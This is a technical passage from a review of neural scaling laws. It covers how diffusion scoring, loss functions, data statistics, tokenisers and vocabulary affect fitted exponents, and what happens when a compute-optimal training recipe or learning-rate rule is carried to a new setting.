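The compute-loss exponent falls ninefold from the top of the table to the bottom, even though the models are identical. With 10 percent of the tokens hidden, the context contains most of the information needed to predict them, so a better model can remove much of the loss. With 90 percent hidden, even a perfect model would have to guess most of the time, so nearly all of the loss is irreducible and more compute hardly lowers it. If the exponent for the reducible loss were 0.178 at every masking rate, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, the exponents in the table would imply that 67 percent of the loss is reducible at the lowest rate and 7 percent at the highest.

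Averaging over the rates gives a single exponent between these extremes. It is not the simple mean. If the loss at rate t is L_t and its exponent is g_t, the exponent of the averaged loss is

g = Σ L_t·g_t / Σ L_t

The blended exponent weights each masking rate's exponent by its loss. For example, if one rate has a loss of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.120, and another has a loss of 6 nats and an exponent of 0.013, the blend is (2 × 0.120 + 6 × 0.013)/8, or 0.040, well below the midpoint of 0.067. High masking rates have the largest losses, so they pull the blended exponent down. The measured values agree with this: the nine exponents have a mean of 0.069, but Madsen and colleagues got 0.054 when they averaged the nine losses before fitting a power law.

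A sum of power laws with different exponents is also not a power law. In the two-rate example, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the low-rate part from 2 nats to 0.87 and the high-rate part only from 6 nats to 5.5. The high-rate part then makes up a larger share of the total, so the blended exponent drops from 0.040 to 0.028. On a plot, the curve flattens as if it were approaching a floor, even though neither part has one in this example.

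The allocation exponent stays between 0.604 and 0.624 across masking rates because the masking rate changes the height and steepness of the loss curves but barely moves the model size at which each one is lowest. The way a group scores a diffusion model therefore affects its compute-loss exponent but has little effect on its allocation exponent.

Madsen and colleagues also compared four ways of estimating the validation loss on the same checkpoints. The compute-loss exponent was 0.071 at a fixed masking rate of 50 percent, 0.054 for the average over nine rates, 0.053 for the standard bound and 0.039 when each text block had its own masking rate. The fitted loss floor ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. The gap between their autoregressive and diffusion exponents, 0.060 and 0.053, is small compared with the spread in exponents across the four methods.

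They describe the block-by-block estimate as another unbiased estimate of the standard bound, but it was the highest of the four, probably because its formula averages over all the hidden tokens in a sequence together. A block with 90 percent of its tokens hidden therefore counts nine times as much as a block with 10 percent hidden. This extra weight on high masking rates raises the loss and flattens its slope. Comparing diffusion exponents across papers requires checking how each paper weights the masking rates, because formulas for the same bound can differ in this.

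Their models also have a higher true floor under the standard bound than an ordinary masked diffusion model would, because even a perfectly trained one cannot use the visible tokens in later blocks. This could account for part of the difference between the fitted floors, which are 1.86 nats for the autoregressive models and 2.66 for the diffusion models. Including a floor still gave a closer prediction for a larger model. Madsen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with a built-in layer of labelled concepts, and it reached a loss of 2.72 nats. Extrapolated from small models of the same kind, a formula with a floor predicted 2.61, and a power law without one predicted about 2.25.

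### Uniform, hybrid and continuous diffusion

Sahoo and colleagues measured how much more compute three kinds of diffusion model need than autoregressive models trained on the same data, using likelihood bounds to score the diffusion models. Masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute when trained on the bound itself, and about 14 times as much with a simpler loss that drops the weight 1/t. A uniform diffusion model called Duo needed about 23 times as much. Eso-LM, a hybrid that predicts hidden tokens in a shuffled order with causal attention, needed about 32 times as much. The scaling-law slopes were similar for all of them.

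Uniform diffusion has the higher multiple, as its harder task would suggest. In the experiments of von Rütte and colleagues, the uniform models' loss was 3.2 percent higher than the masked models' at 10^18 operations but only 1.7 percent higher at 10^21. The fitted compute-loss exponent accordingly rises steadily from 0.0496 for masked noise to 0.0522 for uniform noise. A uniform model with 10 billion parameters, trained with 10^22 operations, also came close to the predicted loss. This is better evidence for a real difference in exponents than a fit to small models alone, though the difference is only 5 percent.

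Continuous diffusion adds random noise to the list of numbers that represents each token, and the model learns to remove it. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RePlaid, an update of an older model of this type called Plaid. Plaid's developers had estimated that it needed 64 times the compute of an autoregressive model. With the same data, budgets and network design as Sahoo and colleagues, RePlaid needed 20 times the compute, compared with 14 for masked diffusion and 22 for Duo in the same set of experiments. RePlaid receives its own earlier guess as an extra input, and without that input the multiple was 27. The best RePlaid models were about 3.4 times smaller than the best autoregressive ones.

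Yang and colleagues changed the network and the experimental protocol together, which may explain much of the drop from 64 to 20. They report that RePlaid's loss falls at a rate comparable to the other models', so here too the kind of noise mainly affects the constant.

However, "comparable" has a different meaning in these two studies. Both groups fitted power laws to perplexity, while Wang, von Rütte, Madsen and their colleagues fitted the loss in nats. Multiplying a loss exponent by the loss gives the local exponent for perplexity. In the middle of the range that Wang and colleagues tested, the autoregressive loss was about 2.59 nats and the masked diffusion bound about 3.09, so their loss exponents of 0.0618 and 0.0623 correspond to perplexity exponents of 0.16 and 0.19. Lines that are parallel on a log-log plot of loss are not parallel on one of perplexity, so exponents from the two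 plots can't go in the same table.

Sahoo and colleagues also warn that bounds are not comparable across types of diffusion, because each type's bound is loose by a different amount. When they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 2.1 trillion tokens, the autoregressive model was the best on all six likelihood-based benchmarks. After further training on mathematics problems, Duo solved 65.8 percent of GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, against 62.9 percent for the autoregressive model and 58.8 percent for masked diffusion. Duo's lead over the autoregressive model is only about one and a half standard errors. Its lead over masked diffusion is larger, although Duo had the worse likelihood bound and the higher compute multiple.

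## Exponents calculated from the data and the loss function

Kaplan, Hoffmann and most later groups got their exponents by training models and fitting curves to the losses. If the data is simple enough, one can calculate the exponent before training any models and see how much of it comes from the loss function. Researchers have since extended these calculations to data closer to real text.

### Learning a table by counting

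A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, so it amounts to a table. Each row lists the probabilities of the tokens that can follow a given token, and a learner can fill in the row by counting how often each token follows.

Suppose the true probabilities in a row are p_1 to p_V, and the learner has seen D examples of what follows. It estimates each probability as the share of examples in which that token came next. The error e_i is the estimate minus p_i. It is zero on average, and its average square is

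average of e_i² = p_i·(1 − p_i)/D

For a token with a probability of 0.2, the typical error is 0.04 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. A hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. Absolute error therefore falls as 1/√D and squared error as 1/D, and both have a floor of zero. (This is the squared error against the true probabilities. Against the token that actually came next, it has a floor of 1 minus the sum of the p_i², and the part above the floor still falls as 1/D.)

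For cross-entropy, expand the logarithm for small errors:

−Σ p_i·ln(p_i + e_i) = S − Σ e_i + Σ e_i²/(2p_i) − ...

S is the entropy of the row, the loss of a learner that knows the true probabilities. The errors add up to zero, because the estimates and the true probabilities both add up to one. Putting in the average of e_i² gives

average loss = S + (V − 1)/(2D)

plus terms that shrink as 1/D² or faster. Cross-entropy therefore approaches its floor as 1/D, like squared error, but the floor is the entropy. Barkeshli and colleagues derive both results and contrast them with a 2017 calculation that gave 1/√D for absolute error.

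The exponent depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Squared error and cross-entropy curve smoothly there, so a small error in a probability raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. Absolute error has a corner at its minimum, so the loss rises in proportion to the error itself. Switching from squared to absolute error halves the exponent for the same learner and data, even after correcting for units or floors.

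A token that makes up a share p of the text gives its row of the table p·D examples, and that row contributes a share p of the loss. When the rows are added up, p cancels, and the excess loss for the whole table is (K − V)/(2D), where K is the number of token pairs that can occur. This holds only once every row has had plenty of examples, which the rows for rare tokens never get in real text.

### What rare words do to the exponent

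In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) pointed out that almost any model with a fixed number of parameters learns at one of these two rates when it has many more examples than parameters. Fitted data exponents for language are usually well below one half, so something else must slow learning. Hutter proposed that the cause is the long tail of rare items.

Under Zipf's law, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s, with s close to 1 for English. Hutter's learner has to label words, each of which always has the same label. It memorises every word it meets and fails only on words it has not seen. After n examples it has met most words with a frequency above 1/n and few of those below. That frequency occurs at a rank of about n^(1/s), and all the words beyond rank k together make up a share of the text that shrinks as k^(1 − s). The error rate is therefore proportional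 to n^(−(1 − 1/s)), and

data exponent = 1 − 1/s

The exponent is 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.09 for s = 1.1. Data with a thinner tail, such as frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, gives an exponent of 1.

The loss function hardly matters here, because an unseen word adds a fixed amount of error under any loss. If the labels are noisy, the learner also has to estimate probabilities for the words it has seen, which adds a term that falls as 1/n for cross-entropy and squared error or 1/√n for absolute error. The term that falls more slowly sets the exponent at large n. When s is below 2, the unseen-word term falls more slowly under every loss, so all three losses have the exponent 1 − 1/s. When s is above 2, absolute error has an exponent of 1/2, while the other two still have 1 − 1/s.

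The formula does poorly on real word frequencies. It gives the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.366 only if s is about 1.58. At s = 1, the predicted exponent is zero and the frequencies of an infinite vocabulary no longer have a finite sum. Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well over a moderate range, but the fit worsened with more data because a real text has a finite number of distinct words.

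Memorising words is also very different from predicting text. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated sequences from an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on down to the tokens. They made the frequencies of the expansion rules follow Zipf's law at one level of the tree. When a network had to name the top symbol from the whole sequence, its error improved little for a long stretch, then fell with Hutter's exponent.

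When transformers predicted the next token, Zipf's law had no effect on the exponent. Rare rules changed the loss floor and the small-scale shape of the curve, but the structure of the tree determined its overall slope. The experiments used 32 symbols with 8 rules each. By the paper's formula, learning one more level of the tree takes 64 times as much data and cuts the loss above the floor fourfold, which gives an exponent of one third for any value of s. The measured curves agreed, from equally common rules to the extreme case where each symbol used only one rule. Real language does not follow such a regular tree, but the result gives reason to doubt that word frequencies alone set the data exponent of a language model.

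### Random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contains none. They built random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked, then generated sequences by walking from node to node, choosing each step at random from the available links. Each node is a token, so the walk is a bigram model, and neither the token frequencies nor the step probabilities follow a power law. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node, kept the best of three random seeds, and included a constant floor when fitting the loss.

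On a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, the size exponent was 1.03 and the data exponent was 0.75. The table gives the exponents for the other graphs. In a scale-free graph, a few nodes have very many links, so the token frequencies follow a power law.

| Graph | Step probabilities | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | equal | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | equal | 1.03 | 0.75 |
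| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | unequal | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 8,192 nodes, scale-free | equal | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | equal | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | unequal | 2.17 | 0.85 |

Adding a power law to the data left the data exponent almost unchanged, at 0.74, whereas changing the size of the graph moved it from 0.68 to 1.36. A power law in D can appear without one in the data because counting alone gives 1/D. Most of the transformers learned more slowly than that. The exponent of 1.36 means faster learning than counting gives, probably because all the steps from a node were equally likely in that graph. A model then needs no further counts once it knows which links exist. With unequal steps, the exponent dropped to 0.85.

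The size exponent is harder to explain, since the counting argument does not involve model size. The evidence for it is also weaker. On the 8,192-node graph, a power law fitted better than an exponential curve by a factor of 24 in mean squared error for data, but only about seven for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted exponents depend on the range of runs included, and that the graph results needed careful tuning. They also suggest that better tuning at every model size might remove the power law in size, because small models often fail to learn a solution they could represent.

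### Simplified language

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on four increasingly complex versions of English. The simplest was sampled from a bigram table built from 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table had a vocabulary of 50,257 and about 33 million distinct pairs. The next two versions were sampled from transformers with one and two layers, and the last was the web text itself.

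| Training text | Estimated floor (nats) | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text, same training set-up | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text, other set-up | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The size exponent halves from the first row to the third, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. These rows use the same vocabulary, model design and loss, so the difference comes from the text. The text also changes the allocation exponent, beta/(alpha + beta), which would be 0.36 for bigram text and 0.48 for text from the two-layer transformer.

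With the same set-up as the other rows, the size exponent for web text is no lower than for text from a two-layer transformer. It drops to 0.35 only in runs with a context of 100 tokens instead of 50, larger batches and a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with model width. Part of the apparent trend from simple to real language may therefore come from the training set-up.

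Counting would give a data exponent of 1 for the bigram text. The measured exponent is only 0.55, probably because most of the 33 million pairs are rare, so most entries in the table still have far too little data for the 1/D rule to apply.

### Predicting the data exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the data exponent of real language models, starting from two measurable properties of a text.

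The exponent h describes how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty about that token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit as n grows, and the part above the limit is assumed to fall as n^(−h). The exponent r describes how the dependence between tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, a V × V matrix, where V is the vocabulary size, compares how often the second occurs n positions after the first with how often it would by chance. The matrix's largest singular value, a measure of its strongest pattern, falls as n^(−r).

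The argument then has three steps.

- A sample of D tokens gives each entry of the matrix with an error of about 1/√D, as in the counting example. A model can detect a dependence at distance n only if n^(−r) is larger than that error, so it needs about n^(2r) tokens.
- With D tokens, the furthest distance a model can use is therefore about D^(1/(2r)).
- If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is the uncertainty that remains there, which is D^(1/(2r)) raised to the power −h.

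The result is

data exponent = h/(2r)

The 2 comes from the square root in the sampling error. If a model learns more slowly than the formula's rate from the context tokens it can use, that slower rate sets the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for the first 12 tokens of context and found that the loss approached its limit faster than the formula's rate, as the argument requires.

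They tested the formula on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. The models had at least 98 million parameters, and larger ones did no better, so only the amount of data limited the loss. The table gives the fitted exponents as 95 percent intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-decay exponent, h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
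| Correlation-decay exponent, r | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted, all datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predictions agree with the fits, with no constants adjusted to make them match. In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss at each context length separately and rescaled the axes with h and r. The curves fell on top of one another, as predicted.

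The evidence for the formula also has weaknesses. The two predictions differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty, so the formula has not yet been tested on two very different texts. The fitted slope falls as more TinyStories data is included, and the last interval only just reaches the predicted range. The value of h for WikiText comes from three points, and r comes from distances up to 32 tokens because the decay changes slope beyond that. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves overlapped best with r between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply a data exponent of about 0.25, but the measured slope stayed near 0.185. At the largest dataset, the usable distance was a few tens of tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of more than 100,000.

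The estimate of h also comes from trained models, since there are too many 16-token contexts to count. Cagnetta and colleagues used the loss of a well-trained model at each context length as a stand-in for the true uncertainty. Other architectures gave compatible values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, so h seems to be a property of the text.

The slopes of 0.185 and 0.141 were fitted to the loss itself, apparently without subtracting a floor, so they should be compared with Kaplan's 0.095 and not with the 0.37 of the refitted Chinchilla law. The test is still valid, because if the loss at D tokens is close to the uncertainty at the usable distance, the slope of the loss is the slope of the uncertainty divided by 2r, with or without a floor.

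### The effect of a new tokeniser on the formula

The formula contains no vocabulary size, and it predicts that the data exponent should stay the same when the tokeniser changes. Suppose a new tokeniser splits every token into about k pieces. Tokens that were n positions apart are now about kn apart. A power law in n is still a power law in kn with the same exponent, so r should not change over long distances. Nor should h, because a context of n old tokens covers the same text as one of kn pieces. The dataset also contains about k times as many tokens, which changes only the constant. This prediction agrees with the earlier experiments on vocabulary, where the exponents hardly moved.

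Both numbers could shift over the short distances that researchers can measure. With a vocabulary of 8,192, 32 tokens span roughly 100 characters. A fit over 32 single characters would cover only about ten of those tokens, and its strongest dependences would come from spelling. Without a floor, h would also depend on how much of the loss per token is reducible, which changes with the tokeniser.

Cagnetta and colleagues used one tokeniser throughout, so their experiments do not test the effect of changing it. They compare their h with a value of 0.23 from an earlier study of single characters, but that study also used mostly news articles and estimated the uncertainty by compressing the text. A direct test would measure h and r on one corpus under two tokenisers and train models on both tokenised versions.

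### A bigram model with an explicit vocabulary

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, keep the vocabulary size V in the calculation. Their model is a bigram table with a bottleneck. It represents each token by a fixed random list of d numbers, where d is the width, and learns only the output layer that turns this list into a prediction. It has d·V adjustable parameters instead of the V² of a full table. They calculate how much its squared error exceeds the full table's on the same data after perfect optimisation, so any scaling in the result comes from limited width, not slow training.

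The answer depends on the Zipf exponent s, where word i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s.

- If s is above 1, the excess error falls as d^(−(s − 1)), a true power law in width with no trace of the vocabulary size.
- If s is exactly 1, the excess for widths far below V is roughly proportional to ln(V/d)/ln V.
- If s is below 1, widening the model barely helps, in the limit of a large vocabulary, until d is a fixed fraction of V.

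Real text is close to the middle case, s = 1. Enoch and Dohmatob measured s as 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText2. Over a limited range, the logarithm in this case looks like a power law, with a local exponent that depends on the vocabulary size. Solving their equation for s = 1 and a width of 768 gives a local exponent of 0.22 with a vocabulary of 32,000, 0.20 with 50,257 and 0.15 with 200,000. The vocabulary therefore changes the fitted size exponent even when parameters are counted correctly.

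The measured excess errors on both datasets closely followed the predicted curves. The theory also includes a smaller term, proportional to the number of distinct tokens divided by the number of training examples. This term shrinks only with more data or a width close to V.

Enoch and Dohmatob argue that these laws match the results of Kaplan and colleagues better than earlier theories do. The comparison is generous, because a real language model learns its token representations, reads much more than one earlier token, trains on cross-entropy and is judged by its loss on new text, whereas the theory measures the fit to the training data. The theory is more useful as a warning that a local size exponent can depend on V even when the parameter count is right. Different causes can also easily produce similar exponents. Enoch and Dohmatob note that Kunstner and Bach (2025) found an exponent of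 1 − 1/s for the number of training steps, the same as Hutter's for the number of examples.

### Squared error on gene expression

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, fitted a size exponent with squared error. The data recorded how active 512 genes were in each of 200,000 cells. Kendiukhov hid 15 percent of the values in a cell and trained a transformer to reconstruct them from the rest, using six model sizes, from 533 to 100 million parameters, with three runs of each. The fit gave an exponent of 0.266 and a loss floor of 1.444.

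This is much larger than Kaplan's 0.076, but the two numbers describe different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a loss in nats without a floor, while Kendiukhov fitted a squared error with one. To get a loss in nats, Kendiukhov converted each squared error into the log-likelihood of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around the model's prediction:

loss in nats = ½·ln(2π·squared error) + ½

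The same 18 runs then gave an exponent of 0.182. The last two rows of the table are straight-line slopes, calculated from the average losses of the smallest model and the best model, which had 19 million parameters.

| Loss | Floor | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.444 | 0.266 |
| Gaussian log-likelihood | 1.592 | 0.182 |
| Squared error | none | 0.035 |
| Gaussian log-likelihood | none | 0.010 |

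Removing the floor, as in Kaplan's fit, changes the exponent from more than three times 0.076 to less than half of it. The slope in the last row has no meaning of its own because gene activity is a continuous quantity, so its log-likelihood depends on the units. Units that made the numbers ten times larger would add ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to every loss and flatten the slope further. Tokens do not have this problem because they have no units.

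Most of the difference between 0.266 and 0.182 comes from the fitted floor rather than from the loss function. Near the floor, a logarithm is almost a straight line, so the two losses should have the same exponent there. However, the fitting program tried floors only up to 99 percent of the lowest loss in any run, and both reported floors appear to sit at that limit. The squared-error floor of 1.444 is 99 percent of 1.459, which is one standard deviation below the average loss of the best model size. The two floors are also not equivalent, since the other floor, 1.592 nats, corresponds to a squared error of 1.414. Fitting the average squared errors with a floor of 1.414 gives an exponent of about 0.20.

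The training runs also make the exponent harder to interpret. The largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. The smallest, with a width of one, strongly affects the fit, although Kendiukhov considers it too small to be informative. Every model trained for 60,000 updates, whereas Kaplan's size law describes models trained almost to convergence on ample data. When Kendiukhov varied the number of cells from 25,000 to 200,000 and kept the number of updates fixed, the loss hardly changed.

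The Gaussian conversion is also rough, because it assumes that the errors have the same variance for every gene. In one of the largest models, squared error was ten times as large for genes near the top of the activity range as for genes near the bottom. Kendiukhov proposes training a model to predict a separate variance for each gene, or to sort the activity levels into bins and use cross-entropy. With bins, the loss would be in nats per value, and its floor would depend on how finely the bins divide the range but not on the units.

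## Carrying a compute-optimal recipe to a new setting

A team training a large model often borrows a scaling law instead of fitting its own, and its tokeniser, data, objective or way of counting parameters usually differs from the original study's. A borrowed recipe has three parts: an allocation exponent, a constant and an expected loss. The constant sets the best model size at a given compute budget, and is usually quoted as a ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. The expected loss is what a run should reach if it follows the exponent and the constant. Some of these parts transfer to a new setting much better than others.

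### Which parts survive

| Change | Allocation exponent | Best tokens per parameter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokeniser | stays near 0.5 | changes, but stays near 60 bytes per parameter | changes, even per byte |
| Causal to masked or diffusion training | 0.46 to 0.63 for text, up to 0.78 for proteins | changes by up to a hundredfold | changes |
| New data | stays near 0.5 for web text and code | changes with data quality | changes, including the floor |
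| All parameter counts off by the same factor | stays | changes by that factor | stays |
| Vocabulary layers left out of the count | rises for small models | drifts with model size | stays |

The expected loss carries over only when the change is in how things are counted, because the models stay the same. The ratio of tokens to parameters shifts with almost any change, and leaving the vocabulary layers out of the count makes it vary with model size. Suppose a team with a 200,000-token vocabulary trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula for the total, that is 48 tokens per non-embedding parameter for a model with 100 million non-embedding parameters, 26 at one billion and 21 at 30 billion. Applying the billion-parameter model's ratio of 26 to the smallest model would train it on about half the right number of tokens.

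Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the Chinchilla parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the best ratio equally at all budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting a constant made it fall.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a reason why the exponents should be the durable part. They propose that for large, well-trained models

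L = L_0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_l/l

where L_0 is the floor, m is the model's width and l its depth. They trace the one-third to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Since N grows as m²·l, the width and depth terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3) at the best shape. The allocation exponent is then exactly one half, the compute-loss exponent is one sixth, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (c_D/c_N)³. Data, architecture and optimiser change only the coefficients. Because of the cube, a 10 percent rise in c_D raises the best ratio by a third.

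They tested this on Pythia, the recovered Chinchilla runs and the public grid of 404 runs, and the fixed exponents fitted all three well. This is limited support, because they dropped the Chinchilla runs with very little data, and a freely fitted floor can compensate for much of the misfit. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted the Chinchilla formula. They got a size exponent of 0.28 and a data exponent of 0.25, each about one standard error below a third, so these independent runs are compatible with fixed exponents of a third.

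The competing view is that the exponents come from the statistics of the text, as in the calculations by Hutter and by Cagnetta and colleagues, so every new domain needs its own exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that both views may be right, with text statistics setting the slope early in training and the softmax setting it later. The protein results are the most likely exception to a universal exponent of one half, but the masked protein runs are also the ones whose tuning is most in doubt.

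### What a wrong exponent costs

Take the refitted Chinchilla constants as the truth, and suppose that a recipe picks exactly the right model at 10^20 operations. With those constants, the best size is

N ≈ 0.12·(C/6)^0.513

At 10^20 operations, this gives 853 million parameters, and D = C/(6N) gives 19.5 billion tokens, or 23 per parameter. At 10^24 operations, it gives 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

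Over that ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.57, which is close to several of the values for diffusion models and causal protein models, makes the model grow 191-fold, to 163 billion parameters. With Kaplan's 0.73 it grows 832-fold, to 710 billion. Because total compute is the same, the larger models are trained on less data.

| Exponent followed | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Total loss | Budget the best recipe would need |
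|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.513 | 96 billion | 1,740 billion | 18 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 | 10^24 |
| 0.57 | 163 billion | 1,020 billion | 6.3 | 0.061 | 0.084 | 1.962 | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| 0.73 | 710 billion | 235 billion | 0.33 | 0.036 | 0.144 | 1.998 | 2.6 × 10^23 |

The last column converts the loss back into compute. Along the best recipe, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178. With an exponent of 0.57, this excess loss is 1.8 percent too high, so the run uses 1.018^(1/0.178), or 1.10, times the compute the best recipe would need to reach the same loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, the excess loss is 27 percent too high and the factor is 3.8.

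*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from moving to Chinchilla's allocation in the same way, as the budget divided by the compute an optimal run would need to reach the same loss.

The real penalty for using the 0.73 exponent is probably larger. The recipe ends at 0.33 tokens per parameter, in the range of the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their refit. Some models in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than others with similar compute, so the formula is known to underestimate loss there.

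### Why small errors are cheap

Because the size and data effects cancel at the best size, a small error in either direction has no first-order effect on the loss, and what remains grows with the square of the error. If a model is m times the best size for its budget, the compute it needs to match the best model is larger by a factor of roughly

e^(½·(alpha + beta)·(ln m)²)

With the refitted constants, a model twice the best size wastes 16 percent of its compute, and one half the best size wastes the same. At four times the best size the waste is about half, and at ten times it is more than 80 percent. (For errors above about fourfold, the short formula overstates the cost, so these figures come from the full law.)

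A wrong exponent causes a larger error in model size the further the compute budget is from the one at which the recipe was calibrated. A recipe with an exponent of 0.73 that is right at 10^20 makes the model 7.4 times too large at 10^24 and wastes a factor of 3.8 in compute. If the recipe were right at 10^22 instead, the model at 10^24 would be only 2.7 times too large and the wasted factor would be 1.4.

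An error in the constant wastes the same fraction of compute at every scale. With compute C and k tokens per parameter, the model size is N = √(C/(6k)), so if k is wrong by a factor of four, N is wrong by a factor of two. A recipe with the correct exponent can therefore still waste 16 percent of every run. The following examples apply this to cases from earlier sections.

- A byte-level model trained on 20 bytes per parameter, because the recipe said 20 tokens, wastes about a tenth of its compute if the best figure is 60.
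- Following the original Chinchilla constants, with their 70 tokens per parameter, wastes about an eighth if 20 is right.
- Giving a masked text encoder the ratio of a causal model wastes from 30 to more than 70 percent, with the exponents that Dervishi and colleagues fitted for encoders.

Many teams deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models on three web datasets at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The loss above the floor fell with compute at nearly the same exponent for every ratio, and only the constant shifted, as the Chinchilla law predicts. If alpha and beta are both 0.357, the average of the refitted values, training at 32 times the best ratio takes about 2.7 times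 the compute to reach a given loss, but the model is 3.4 times smaller.

### DeepSeek's own fit

DeepSeek fitted its own recipe before training its first large models. According to a later edition of the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), it ran isoFLOP sweeps at eight budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations, with about ten models at each, and fitted the learning rate and batch size to the budget too. The result was

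M = 0.1715·C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316·C^0.4757

M must be the compute spent per token, about six times the number of parameters, and not the non-embedding model size as the survey describes it, because the two constants in DeepSeek's recipe multiply to one, which gives C = M·D. On that reading, the recipe at 10^20 operations gives about 875 million parameters and 19 billion tokens, close to the 853 million and 19.5 billion from the refitted Chinchilla constants. At 10^24 it gives about 110 billion parameters and 14 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, that choice would waste less than one percent of the compute.

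The recipe transferred well between two companies with different data, tokenisers and training code. DeepSeek also reported that the best split depends on data quality, with better data needing fewer tokens per parameter. This fits the Chinchilla law, because cleaner data should lower the constant B in the data term. With both exponents at 0.357, a 10 percent lower B reduces the best ratio by about a quarter, though a team that ignored the change would waste less than one percent of its compute. The size of the gap between the two companies' recipes depends on which Chinchilla constants one uses. At 10^24 operations, the original constants give 62 tokens per parameter and the refitted ones give 18, compared with DeepSeek's 14, so the refitted constants leave very little for data quality to explain.

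### Do learning-rate rules transfer?

A poorly tuned optimiser can distort an allocation exponent, as the Kaplan reproductions showed, so a team moving a recipe also needs the right learning rate and batch size. Step Law, a set of rules that Li and colleagues published in 2025 from about 3,700 runs, gives both as power laws:

learning rate = 1.79·N^−0.713·D^0.307

batch size = 0.58·D^0.571 tokens

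Li and colleagues fitted these to models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters. In that range, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.094 percent of the best found by exhaustive search.

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested the rules on much smaller models. They trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 2,048, small enough that the output layer would not dominate the models. Their main fit used 815 runs, covering 25 combinations of model size and token budget, with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each. The power-law form held, but the fitted rules were

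learning rate = 0.0985·N^−0.508·D^0.238

batch size = 0.00036·D^0.931 tokens

Step Law's learning rate was too high in every combination, by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6 (median 4.0). In an early set of 12 combinations, following Step Law raised the loss by a median of 3.6 percent. Judging by how quickly the best losses fall with compute in their results, making up for that increase takes about 1.4 times the compute. One of Step Law's structural claims held, that the best batch size depends on the number of tokens and not on the number of parameters.

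The overshoot shrank from about fivefold at 0.25 million parameters to 3.3-fold at 2 million. An error that changes with scale like this can bias an allocation exponent. Applying the small-model rules to large runs is no safer. For a run of 100 billion tokens, they would give a batch nearly six times larger than Step Law does.

This test cannot show that size was the cause, because the data, vocabulary and warmup length changed along with it. Romanyukov and colleagues also used a single random seed, and their main fit stops at 2 million parameters. That leaves the range from about 5 to 59 million untested, and many low-compute sweeps use models in that range.

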